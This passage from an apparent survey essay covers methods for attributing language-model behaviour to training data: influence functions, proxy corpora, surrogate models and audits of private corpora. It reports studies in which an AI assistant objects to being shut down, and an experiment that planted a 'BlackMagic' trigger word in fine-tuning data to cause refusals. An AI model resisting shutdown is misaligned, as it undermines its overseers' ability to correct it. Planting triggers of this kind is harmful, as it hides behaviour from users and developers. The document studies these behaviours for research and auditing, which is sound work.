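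### Recognisable text or diffuse signals

The evidence suggests that models learn dangerous knowledge from recognisable text. A list of keywords was enough to find that text, and models trained without it did not learn the knowledge from the other 90% of the corpus.

The evidence on toxicity is mixed. When Coalson and colleagues replaced the documents that a classifier rated as toxic, the toxicity score fell to 61% of its original value. Classifier errors don't easily explain the remainder, because the same classifier measured the result. Some of it may come from toxic lines in long documents that seemed acceptable overall, which would mean the filter was too coarse. The rest could come from text that isn't toxic, such as arguments or crime reports, from which a model could still learn how an insult might continue. The results can't separate these explanations.

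Misaligned statements that a model makes about itself are harder to judge. Tice and colleagues show that text about AI matters, and a developer can find most of it by searching for a few terms. But one of the sequences with the highest estimated influence on the shutdown answer was about a man in a desert. If that estimate is right, a filter for AI-related text would miss an influential document, and nobody would want to remove every story about people trying to stay alive.

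These results may be compatible if the effect of missing text depends on the task. A model trained on no text about a virus can't answer technical questions about it, but a model trained on no text about AI must still respond when a user threatens to shut it down, and it will probably respond as people and fictional characters do to threats. Filtering would then work well for removing facts but only partly for changing behaviour, and adding examples of the desired behaviour would change it more. The large effect of the documents about well-behaved AI is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

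Because Tice and colleagues have released their models and data, other researchers could test the idea without pretraining a new model. They could ask the shutdown question of a model trained on the ordinary corpus and one trained with little text about AI, then compute influence for both answers. If the second model's answer still opposes shutdown and its most influential sequences are stories of human survival, the behaviour has sources that a topic filter can't remove. If its answer accepts shutdown, writing about AI was probably the main source. The models have 6.9 billion parameters, between the two sizes that Grosse and colleagues compared, so the influence rankings might still reflect word overlap. Tracing a direction for self-preservation as well as the answer would help rule that out.

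## Can another corpus or a smaller model stand in for the real one?

Most of the findings so far come from researchers who could read the corpus of the model they studied. Outsiders can't read the corpus behind a model such as Llama 3.1, and researchers who do have a corpus may lack the hardware to compute gradients with the full-sized model. Researchers can use a proxy corpus, which is public text, in place of an unreleased corpus. They can also use scores from a surrogate, which is a smaller or different model, in place of scores from the original model.

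### What each method needs

Influence functions use the candidate documents to compute gradients and a sample of the corpus to estimate the curvature. A proxy corpus probably does less harm when used for the curvature than for the candidates, because the curvature is an average, which Ruis and colleagues estimated from only 100,000 documents. But it can still distort the scores. Suppose medical text is a hundred times rarer in the proxy than in the real corpus, and one direction in the parameters matters only for medical text. The estimated curvature along that direction would be 0.01 instead of 1. With damping of 0.1, the formula would divide by 0.11 instead of 1.1, so medical documents would look ten times too influential in that direction.

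Text search only finds matches in the corpus it indexes, so searching a different corpus shows whether a phrase appears in public text, not whether the model trained on it. A substitute corpus also can't supply the order in which the model saw its training data, because the substitute's documents had no position in the original run. Retraining on other text produces a different model. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on Common Corpus with and without a grammatical construction, and their results apply to those models rather than to one that already existed.

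*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids computing a gradient for each document. It trains one copy of the model on the output being traced for ten steps, and a second copy for ten steps in the opposite direction. It ranks the training documents by how much their loss differs between the two copies. The method still needs the corpus, to rank its documents and to compute the average squared gradients that scale each update. In a test with four outputs from a small model trained on 2 million tokens of literature, retraining without the top-ranked passages raised the loss more than retraining without those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko.

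| Method | Text needed from the corpus | Weights and checkpoints | Data order | Main compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | Candidate documents, and a sample for the curvature | Final weights | No | One gradient per candidate |
| Gradient index (TrackStar) | Every document the index should cover | Final weights and the optimizer's running averages | No | One gradient per document, plus storage |
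| TracIn and SOURCE | Candidate documents | Several checkpoints | Helpful but not essential | One gradient per candidate and checkpoint |
| MAGIC | The exact training sequence | Enough saved states to replay the run | Yes | More than the original run for each query |
| In-run data Shapley | The training batches, during the run | The model as it trains | No | A small addition to the run |
| Bidirectional optimisation | Candidate documents and average squared gradients | Final weights | No | A short training run per query, then two loss calculations per candidate |
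| Text search | Every document | None | No | An index on disk |
| Unlearning | Documents to forget and others to retain | Final weights | No | A short training run per test |
| Retraining | The whole corpus, so that researchers can change it | None | Only to hold it constant | At least one new run per change |

Even the methods that need only final weights take a lot of compute. Matlin and colleagues used about 37,000 GPU-hours, or more than four years on a single GPU, to study social reasoning in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. That total includes the unlearning tests and classifying the full corpus, but they computed influence for less than 0.5% of the unique documents.

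### Text that the model may not have read

In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) used RedPajama, a public corpus, as a proxy to study the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They made the model unlearn 48 datasets, one at a time, and tested it on 31 benchmarks after each. Most of the datasets were parts of RedPajama. To limit the damage to other knowledge, they alternated unlearning with ordinary training on the rest of RedPajama. They stopped unlearning a dataset when the model predicted its text as badly as the original model had predicted a scrambled version of it.

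Unlearning was fairly selective. Unlearning the mathematics articles in Wikipedia raised the model's perplexity on them from 5.6 to 28.1. Perplexity on physics articles rose from 5.5 to 10.6, and perplexity on linguistics articles barely changed. In the main experiment, mathematical text and programming problems had a large effect on mathematical reasoning. Forgetting common algorithms harmed code generation more than forgetting any one programming language.

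RedPajama, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a replication of Llama's pretraining corpus, follows the recipe for the first Llama model. Llama 2's recipe is not public. The algorithm problems came from a separate public collection, so Llama 2 may never have trained on them in that form. Matlin and colleagues object that a proxy may differ from the actual pretraining data. They consider models without a released corpus unsuitable for document-level gradient attribution, even if the weights are public.

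A proxy corpus is easiest to justify when the question is about kinds of text. Many developers start from Common Crawl, so their corpora probably share many pages. About 87% of the unique documents in the Olmo 3 mix come from Common Crawl or PDFs. If 1,000 pages in a private corpus explain a programming concept and a proxy contains 300 of them, a tracing method will probably rank the same kind of page highest in both. However, outsiders can't measure how much a proxy overlaps with a private corpus, and the overlap will vary by subject.

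Zhao and colleagues' broad conclusions may therefore hold for Llama 2. But unlearning a set of documents can damage a skill even if the model didn't learn it from them, so the results don't show that the model learned mathematics from the documents the researchers used.

The problems are more serious for single documents. The influence formula has no term for whether the model trained on a document, so unseen text can get a high influence score, just as it can get a high tail-patch score. Unseen text may even score higher, because a document's gradients shrink as the model learns it. If the model gives the key token a probability of 0.9 in the real source and 0.5 in an unseen page that states the same fact, the factor 1 − p in the gradient is five times larger for the unseen page.

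A researcher could try to remove the documents the model had not trained on, but these are hard to identify. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared OLMo 2 models trained on a set of injected documents with control models that were not. Injecting an arXiv paper raised its log-probability by 0.0232 per token. But the log-probability of uninjected papers also rose, by 0.0421 per token, apparently because the model had read similar ones. A researcher who didn't allow for this would attribute the sum of the two effects to the injection, when nearly two thirds of it would come from other papers. The effect on uninjected Wikipedia pages was smaller, at 0.0107 per token.

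A proxy also can't contain a private document that was decisive for the answer. A researcher who finds no supporting document in the real corpus has learned something about the answer, but a proxy may be missing the source, and the method will still return top-ranked documents. Licensed archives, text developers generated with their own models, and post-training conversations are especially likely to be missing.

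### Attempts on models with private corpora

Several studies published in 2025 and 2026 tried to trace what proprietary models had learned, but they examined memorisation or a small set of documents that the researchers chose. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, tested whether models such as GPT-4 could fill in surprising words removed from a passage. A model that can do this has probably memorised the text. The test needs neither weights nor token probabilities. It can provide evidence that a model memorised a text, but not that the text influenced a particular answer about something else.

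Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Daunce*, describe their work as the first data attribution on proprietary language models, to their knowledge. They fine-tune many slightly different copies of a model and record the loss of each copy on a training example and on the query. The score is the covariance between the two sets of losses:

I(z, q) = Σₖ (Lₖ(z) − mean of L(z)) (Lₖ(q) − mean of L(q)) / (K − 1)

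where K is the number of copies. If three copies have losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 on the example, and 2.0, 2.3 and 1.7 on the query, the score is (0 + 0.06 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.06. A positive score means that copies which do worse on the example also tend to do worse on the query. The method doesn't need gradients, so it works through a company's fine-tuning service.

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI models on 5,000 multiple-choice examples. They altered 500 of these by inserting the word "BlackMagic" and replacing the answer with a refusal. When the word triggered a refusal, the top-ranked examples consistently included altered ones. This is impressive for a model they could not inspect, but they had supplied all the examples themselves. Tracing an answer to OpenAI's pretraining data would require the candidate documents, which they didn't have.

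*Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of Wikipedia advocacy, applied TrackStar to Llama 3.1 8B, whose corpus Meta has not released, and ranked 72 documents. The ranking can show which of the 72 align best with an answer, but not how they compare with the billions of documents that Meta may have used. The study also fine-tuned a model on the documents and used MAGIC to trace the effects of that training, for which the corpus was known.

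Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, solved the same problem by continuing the pretraining of nine open-weight models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and variants of them, then asking questions about the articles. They also wrote decoys that kept an article's topic and style but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. The best of 11 text-matching methods found a correct source in its top ten results for 37.3% of answers, compared with 52.2% for a ranking model that Li and colleagues trained for the task. These averages include questions that they had disguised, for example by putting them inside a role-play.

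The planted articles test whether a method can find a source known to be among the candidates. The best method still missed it almost half the time. Li and colleagues also treat the task as finding documents that support an answer, and leave causal influence to other methods.

### Smaller models in place of large ones

A surrogate model saves compute, but it works only if the same documents matter to both models. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on each of ten datasets and checked whether the datasets that lowered a small model's loss also lowered the loss of a 760-million-parameter model. A 57-million-parameter model needs 175 times less compute, because it is about 13 times smaller and trains on about 13 times fewer tokens. Its losses still correlated strongly with the large model's on most of the six test sets.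 Small models could be good surrogates even when their accuracy was no better than guessing.

Agreement was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests, especially for the smallest models. Agreement on individual questions was also much better for HellaSwag, a test of plausible sentence endings, than for SQuAD. Small models may therefore be unreliable for tracing facts. The comparisons were also between whole datasets, such as Wikipedia, which differ far more than two documents on the same subject.

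Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution to individual training examples, but only with image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores with small models and measured how well these scores predicted the outputs of the largest model. On ImageNet, using a surrogate 1,000 times smaller lowered the linear datamodeling score only from 0.21 to 0.19. The small drop is encouraging, but a score of 0.21 is low enough that attributions from both models could share large errors.

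Evidence from toxicity also favours surrogates. Coalson and colleagues used a 160-million-parameter model to select tokens, and the same selection still reduced toxicity in models of up to about 1 billion parameters trained on the same corpus. But they averaged over many toxic completions, and toxic text is probably easy for a small model to recognise.

Grosse and colleagues' results suggest that a smaller model can be a poor stand-in when the behaviour is more abstract. A researcher who traced the assistant's objection to being shut down with only their smaller model would have attributed the answer to coincidental wording and missed the influence of science fiction. Their examples are few, but they compare models that differ 64-fold in size and involve the kind of behaviour that safety researchers want to explain. A surrogate from another model family has the further problem that it learned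 from a different corpus.

Researchers can also build the surrogate from the target model, but ordinary compression is not enough. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a small network, compressed by keeping only the largest components of each weight matrix. At low levels of compression the loss hardly changed, but the ranking of training examples by influence deteriorated much faster. A surrogate can therefore make nearly the same predictions as the original model and still be a poor guide to which training examples influenced it most.

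The IProX method weights each component by the typical size of the inputs and output gradients that pass through it. Suppose a matrix has two components, of size 3 and 1, and only one can be kept. Ordinary compression keeps the larger. But if inputs are typically 0.1 along the larger component and 1 along the smaller, and the output gradients are equal, the weighted sizes are 0.3 and 1, so IProX keeps the smaller. It then trains the compressed model further so that its gradients and predictions match those of the original.

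For Qwen3-4B, a 1.5-billion-parameter surrogate built this way selected better fine-tuning data on average than the ready-made 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did. On Llama 3.2, the method used less than half the compute of the full 3-billion-parameter model. These tests measured how well models performed after training on the selected data. Two surrogates could select equally useful data but trace the same answer to different documents.

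### Predicting influence from the text

Another shortcut is to train a small model to predict influence scores from a document's text. *MATES*, by Yu, Das and Xiong, does this during pretraining. The researchers take a sample of documents, run one training step on each, and record how much the step lowers the loss on a reference task. A small BERT model learns to predict these results and scores the rest of the corpus, and the researchers use its scores to select data for the next 10,000 steps. Selecting data this way raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on nine tests from 46.4% to 47.5%.

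More important for attribution, the influence scores changed quickly during training. Scores at step 10,000 had a correlation of only 0.317 with scores at step 40,000 in the same model, and the correlation between steps 30,000 and 40,000 was 0.623. A surrogate therefore has to match the model's stage of training as well as its size, and a predictor fitted to one checkpoint may not describe the finished model.

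*Influcoder* (2026) trains a text encoder to imitate gradient rankings from a larger model. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the encoder searched 5,473 candidates for the training examples that stated a given fact. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.830, against 0.836 for comparing the gradients directly, and it took 7 seconds instead of 889, after about 8 minutes of setup. But its accuracy dropped significantly on text unlike its training data, which is a serious limitation for a web corpus. The paper does not establish how much larger than the encoder the target model can be.

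### Hiding an open corpus

Researchers could measure how much is lost by using a proxy corpus if they treated an open model as if it were closed. For a few hundred queries to Olmo 3, they could rank documents from a large sample of its real corpus by influence, then do the same with public text collected by someone else. The weights and method would stay the same, so differences between the rankings would come from the text.

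The comparison should test kinds of text and individual documents separately. For kinds of text, the researchers could sort both samples into topics and formats, as Matlin and colleagues did, and correlate the groups' average scores. For individual documents, they could count how many of the 100 highest-ranked documents from the real corpus have a copy or close paraphrase among the proxy's top 100. Repeating the comparison with a second random sample of the real corpus in place of the proxy would show how much agreement to expect at best. The queries should include common facts, rare facts and behaviour that developers add in post-training, because the proxy would probably do worst on the last two.

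Repeating the calculation with a smaller Olmo model on the real corpus would show how much the smaller model changes the scores, separately from any effect of changing the corpus. High agreement would show that the substitutes can replace the originals, but the original scores could still be wrong. To check them, the researchers would still need to remove some of the top-ranked documents and retrain.

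No published study appears to have run this test on a pretraining corpus. The closest is a fine-tuning experiment by Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*. They assumed an outsider has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning but none of the fine-tuning data. Their method searches public text for passages whose combined training updates would move the starting weights towards the fine-tuned ones. They selected 1,000 passages, trained a new model on them, and compared it with models trained on random public text and on the true fine-tuning data.

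| Task | Random public text | Selected public text | True data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News), accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia), accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB), accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Web documents, Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity (lower is better) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

The selected passages were much better training data than random ones, but they were hardly more similar to the true data. For the web documents, the measured distance from the true data was 1.331 for random text and 1.329 for the selected text. For the news task, it was 1.11 for random text and 1.07 for the selected text. Public text can therefore reproduce much of what a model learned without resembling its training documents.

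Morris and colleagues did not trace individual answers, and their method would be hard to extend to pretraining. It needs the model's initial weights, which for a pretrained model are random numbers that few developers publish. It also relies on the first training updates pointing roughly towards the finished model, which is a much stronger assumption for a run of trillions of tokens than for fine-tuning on 10,000 examples.

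## Can outsiders check findings made on private corpora?

If outsiders can't find a good substitute for a private corpus, they have to rely on what its owner publishes. The main evidence on where models get their mathematical reasoning and their answers about being shut down is based on private corpora. Grosse and colleagues used Anthropic's, and Ruis and colleagues used Cohere's.

### What four studies let a reader check

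| Study | Model | Corpus | What the researchers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Private | Private | The queries, the top ten sequences for some of them, and crowdworkers' summaries of influential sequences |
| Ruis and colleagues | Cohere's | Private | The questions and redacted versions of some documents |
| Chang and colleagues | Not in the release they list | Public (C4) | The prompts, the model's outputs and a viewer for the top passages |
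| Matlin and colleagues | Public (Olmo 3) | Public (Dolma 3) | Code, document samples, influence scores and unlearned models |

The Anthropic study prints the passage about Hal, so readers can judge whether it resembles the assistant's objection to being shut down. They can also test the study's general claims on other models. For example, Grosse and colleagues found that a sequence's influence falls almost to zero when its key phrases appear in the opposite order. Anyone with an open model can write test sentences, reverse the order of their key phrases and compute the influence scores.

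Readers can't check the rankings. Grosse and colleagues write that all of the small model's top 20 sequences for the shutdown query shared short strings of words with the query, but they print only the top ten, so nobody outside Anthropic can check the other ten.

Ruis and colleagues provide their question sets, so another team could test on an open model whether the same documents again influence different slope questions. The results could refute the idea that language models in general learn procedures this way, but not the specific finding that the answers to reasoning questions almost never appeared in the top 500 documents for Cohere's models. That finding covers 40 questions for each of two models, or 40,000 places in the rankings, and readers see only a few redacted examples. The finding that code is overrepresented among the influential documents also depends on the make-up of a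 corpus that only Cohere can measure.

Outsiders can check much more of the study by Chang and colleagues. They can confirm that a retrieved passage is in C4, decide whether it states the fact, and rerun the BM25 search. The viewer also covers commonsense questions, arithmetic and open-ended text. But the influence rankings and tail-patch scores depend on the 8-billion-parameter model, which the researchers don't list among their releases.

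A team could train a similar model because the data are public. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so two passes through C4 would take about 1.5 × 10²² calculations. A modern graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need about 11,000 hours. The new model would have different random starting values, so its rankings for single queries could differ, but the averages over 5,415 queries should be similar if the original findings are right.

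Outsiders can in principle recompute everything in the study of social reasoning, and the researchers have also released more data than they first planned. Matlin and colleagues said in their paper that they would release only averages for groups of documents, to reduce the risk of exposing sensitive text, and in July 2026 their project page still described document scores as "deliberately not released". By late August, HCAI-Lab, which hosts the data, listed the scores of individual documents and the gradient index as public. In November it had a 31.3-gigabyte release with a guide that matches each section of the paper to its data.

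This access makes errors easier to resolve. The paper gives two different ranges for the correlations among the comparison tests, and anyone can find out which is right by calculating three correlations from the published table of group scores. With a private study, a reader who noticed the same discrepancy would have to ask the authors.

### The developers' case

Developers can argue that they have the largest models and that influence patterns change with model size. Grosse and colleagues found that, for some of the more sophisticated behaviours, sensible patterns appeared only in their largest models. Outside researchers could not reproduce this finding, so they would have missed it if they had ignored everything they could not reproduce.

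The argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The largest of the fully open K2 Horizon models has about seven times as many parameters as Anthropic's largest model in the study. But models of similar size can differ in ability. In a comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, the fully open 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 54.7 on a set of mathematics tests and 30.7 on code, while Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with a private corpus, scored 67.2 and 46.1. If a worrying behaviour appears only in the most capable models, private developers will probably see it first.

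Privacy and copyright also give developers reasons not to publish a corpus. Web text contains personal details, and legal complaints have forced hosts to take down public datasets. Matlin and colleagues worried about exposing sensitive text even though their corpus was already public. Publishing a company's corpus would also show competitors how it selects text and give copyright holders a list of what it copied.

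These are good reasons to withhold the documents, but not all information about them. A developer could publish the number of documents it scored, the distribution of the scores, and the topic and format of each of the top 500 documents without releasing any text.

### The critics' case

Critics object that the developer chooses the queries, ranks the documents, decides which to show and describes them. It may also prefer one answer. Grosse and colleagues asked whether Anthropic's assistant was planning or imitating stories about AI, and imitation is the more reassuring conclusion for Anthropic. Similarly, a finding that models don't retrieve their answers is convenient for any company that authors accuse of copying.

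Nothing suggests that either team slanted its results. Grosse and colleagues printed long extracts, had crowdworkers summarise the sequences, and warned that they had probably missed sequences that were more influential. But a reader can't tell a careful private study from a careless one if both show a few plausible documents.

Claims that documents are missing are harder to check. A published passage is good evidence that a passage of its kind ranked highly, but showing that none did requires the whole ranking. The case against planning rests partly on the absence of influential sequences about complex plans, and the case against memorised reasoning partly on the absence of answers. If a filter or a faulty search had dropped the relevant documents, the published examples would look the same.

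Redaction also makes the findings harder to check. Readers can see that a document explained the slope formula but may not be able to find the original page or read the text around it.

### What replication takes

Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) presents the social reasoning study as proof that openness lets independent researchers do work that had mostly happened inside large companies. Ai2 has an interest in that conclusion. Matlin says in the article that Ai2 released enough for outsiders to "investigate the model and reproduce it from scratch as needed". By the calculation used for the C4 model, training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model would take about 170,000 GPU-hours, more than four times the 37,000 that the whole study used.

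Matlin and colleagues break down the study's compute as follows:

| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Sorting 1.26 billion documents by topic and format | 8,000 |
| Computing gradients for 5.68 million documents | 20,000 |
| Computing query gradients for six tests | 20 |
| Estimating the curvature | 192 |
| Trial runs | 1,500 |
| Unlearning | 6,000 |
| Evaluation | 500 |

The researchers rounded the total up to 37,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $110,000 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. That is too much for many university groups. Computing gradients for all 1.26 billion documents at the same speed would take about 4.4 million GPU-hours, nearly four times as much as base training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model.

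A second team that had the gradient index could trace six new tests without repeating all of the original computation. It would need about 20 GPU-hours to compute the query gradients, and the comparison with the documents runs on ordinary processors. Mistakes in the index would affect the team's results, so it should recompute some of the gradients, which would take about 200 GPU-hours for a random 1%. Releasing intermediate results can therefore matter as much as releasing the corpus.

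### Repeating the study on an open model

If a developer won't release its corpus, other researchers can repeat its study on an open model, provided that model can do the task. Fully open models differ widely in ability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Ettinger and colleagues report scores of 75.5% for Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), 48.2% for Apertus (8 billion) and 30.0% for Gaperon (8 billion).

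The bigger difficulty is interpreting a replication that gives a different result. The parts of a corpus that support a skill can differ even between open models, as Matlin and colleagues found when they repeated their study. So if researchers found no science fiction behind Olmo 3's answers about being shut down, that would not show that the Anthropic study was wrong. Replication can test whether a pattern is general, but not what was in a private corpus.

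### Auditors and secure computing

An auditor who had the private corpus, the model's weights and enough processors to compute gradients could check the original finding directly. An evaluator who can only query the model, or even inspect its weights, has no documents to rank. An agreement between a developer and an outside evaluator therefore has to mention training data explicitly to cover attribution.

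The auditor should also choose some of the queries. Otherwise the developer could prepare its answers, or offer only queries for which the ranking looks harmless. A contract might stop the auditor from publishing documents, but it should allow them to report disagreements. Readers who can't see the documents would have to trust the auditor, who may depend on the developer for payment and future access.

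A secure computing environment reduces how much outside researchers have to trust the developer. The developer loads the corpus and model into it, and the researchers submit their code. They never see the documents, only approved results, such as the share of top-ranked documents on each topic. Some processors can also sign a record of the program and files they used, so the researchers can confirm that the developer ran their code unchanged.

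Such a system still has two weaknesses. Detailed results can leak what is in the corpus, since a researcher could trace a query built from a particular book and infer from the scores whether the book was included. Returning fewer, less precise results reduces this risk but makes the check less thorough. The signed record also doesn't prove that the model was trained on the files in the system, so a developer could load a cleaned copy.

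### Committing to a corpus

A cryptographic commitment makes it harder to substitute a different corpus later. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

Suppose a corpus has four documents, d₁ to d₄, and H is the hash function. The developer computes

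h₁ = H(d₁), h₂ = H(d₂), h₃ = H(d₃), h₄ = H(d₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

and publishes only the root. To prove later that d₃ was in the corpus, the developer reveals d₃, h₄ and h₁₂. Anyone can then compute h₃, h₃₄ and the root and compare it with the published one. For the 1.26 billion documents behind Olmo 3, the proof for one document would need 31 hashes, or about a kilobyte. Developers add a secret random number to each document before hashing it, so that the revealed hashes don't help others guess the neighbouring documents.

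Commitments would help auditors detect documents left out of a report. Suppose a developer has committed to the 5 million documents it scored but has left 50 of the true top 500 out of its report. An auditor scores a random sample of 100,000 committed documents, or 2%, and checks whether any unreported one belongs in the top 500. The chance of catching at least one of the 50 is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the developer had left out only one document, the chance would be 2%. Scoring the sample would take about 350 GPU-hours at the speed Matlin and colleagues achieved with a 7-billion-parameter model.

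But the root alone doesn't show that the model trained on the committed documents, or that it trained on nothing else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this with a proof of training data, a procedure that convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. The developer gives the verifier a record of the run, including its data and checkpoints. The developer also commits to the random seed in advance, which makes it harder to invent a convincing record afterwards. The verifier can then test the record, because a model temporarily fits data it has just seen unusually well. If the record lists a document between two checkpoints, the model's predictions should improve more on that document than on similar text from the first checkpoint to the second.

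A verifier can also replay parts of the training run, but small deceptions are hard to catch. Suppose the run has 10,000 segments and the developer used undeclared text in ten of them. Replaying 100 random segments would have about a 10% chance of catching the deception. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, that check would take the original cluster about 11 hours. A 95% chance of detection would require replaying about 26% of the run, which would take about 12 days.

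Even a perfect proof of training data would establish only which documents the influence scores should cover. It would not show why a document was in the corpus or whether its score correctly estimates its effect.

### An audit that could settle the dispute

The disagreement is partly about whether private reports are accurate, which researchers could measure. Cohere could commit to the 5 million documents that Ruis and colleagues sampled and let an auditor repeat the ranking. The auditor could trace a model's 40 published reasoning questions and 40 new ones that critics write after the commitment, all in one pass over the sample. At the speed of the Olmo 3 study, this would take roughly 5,000 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and perhaps five times as many for the 35-billion-parameter one.

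If the auditor again found almost no answers among the top 500 documents for either the old or the new questions, critics would have little reason to suspect that secrecy had distorted the result. If the auditor found answers for ten of the new questions, the case against memorisation would be much weaker, whether the discrepancy came from a mistake, a biased choice of questions or a real difference between the old and new questions.

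Anthropic could allow the same check for the shutdown query. The auditor would rank the sequences again and publish the type of each of the top 500, including any about planning. The audits would have to cover several developers, preferably not chosen by the developers themselves, because a company that volunteers probably expects to pass.
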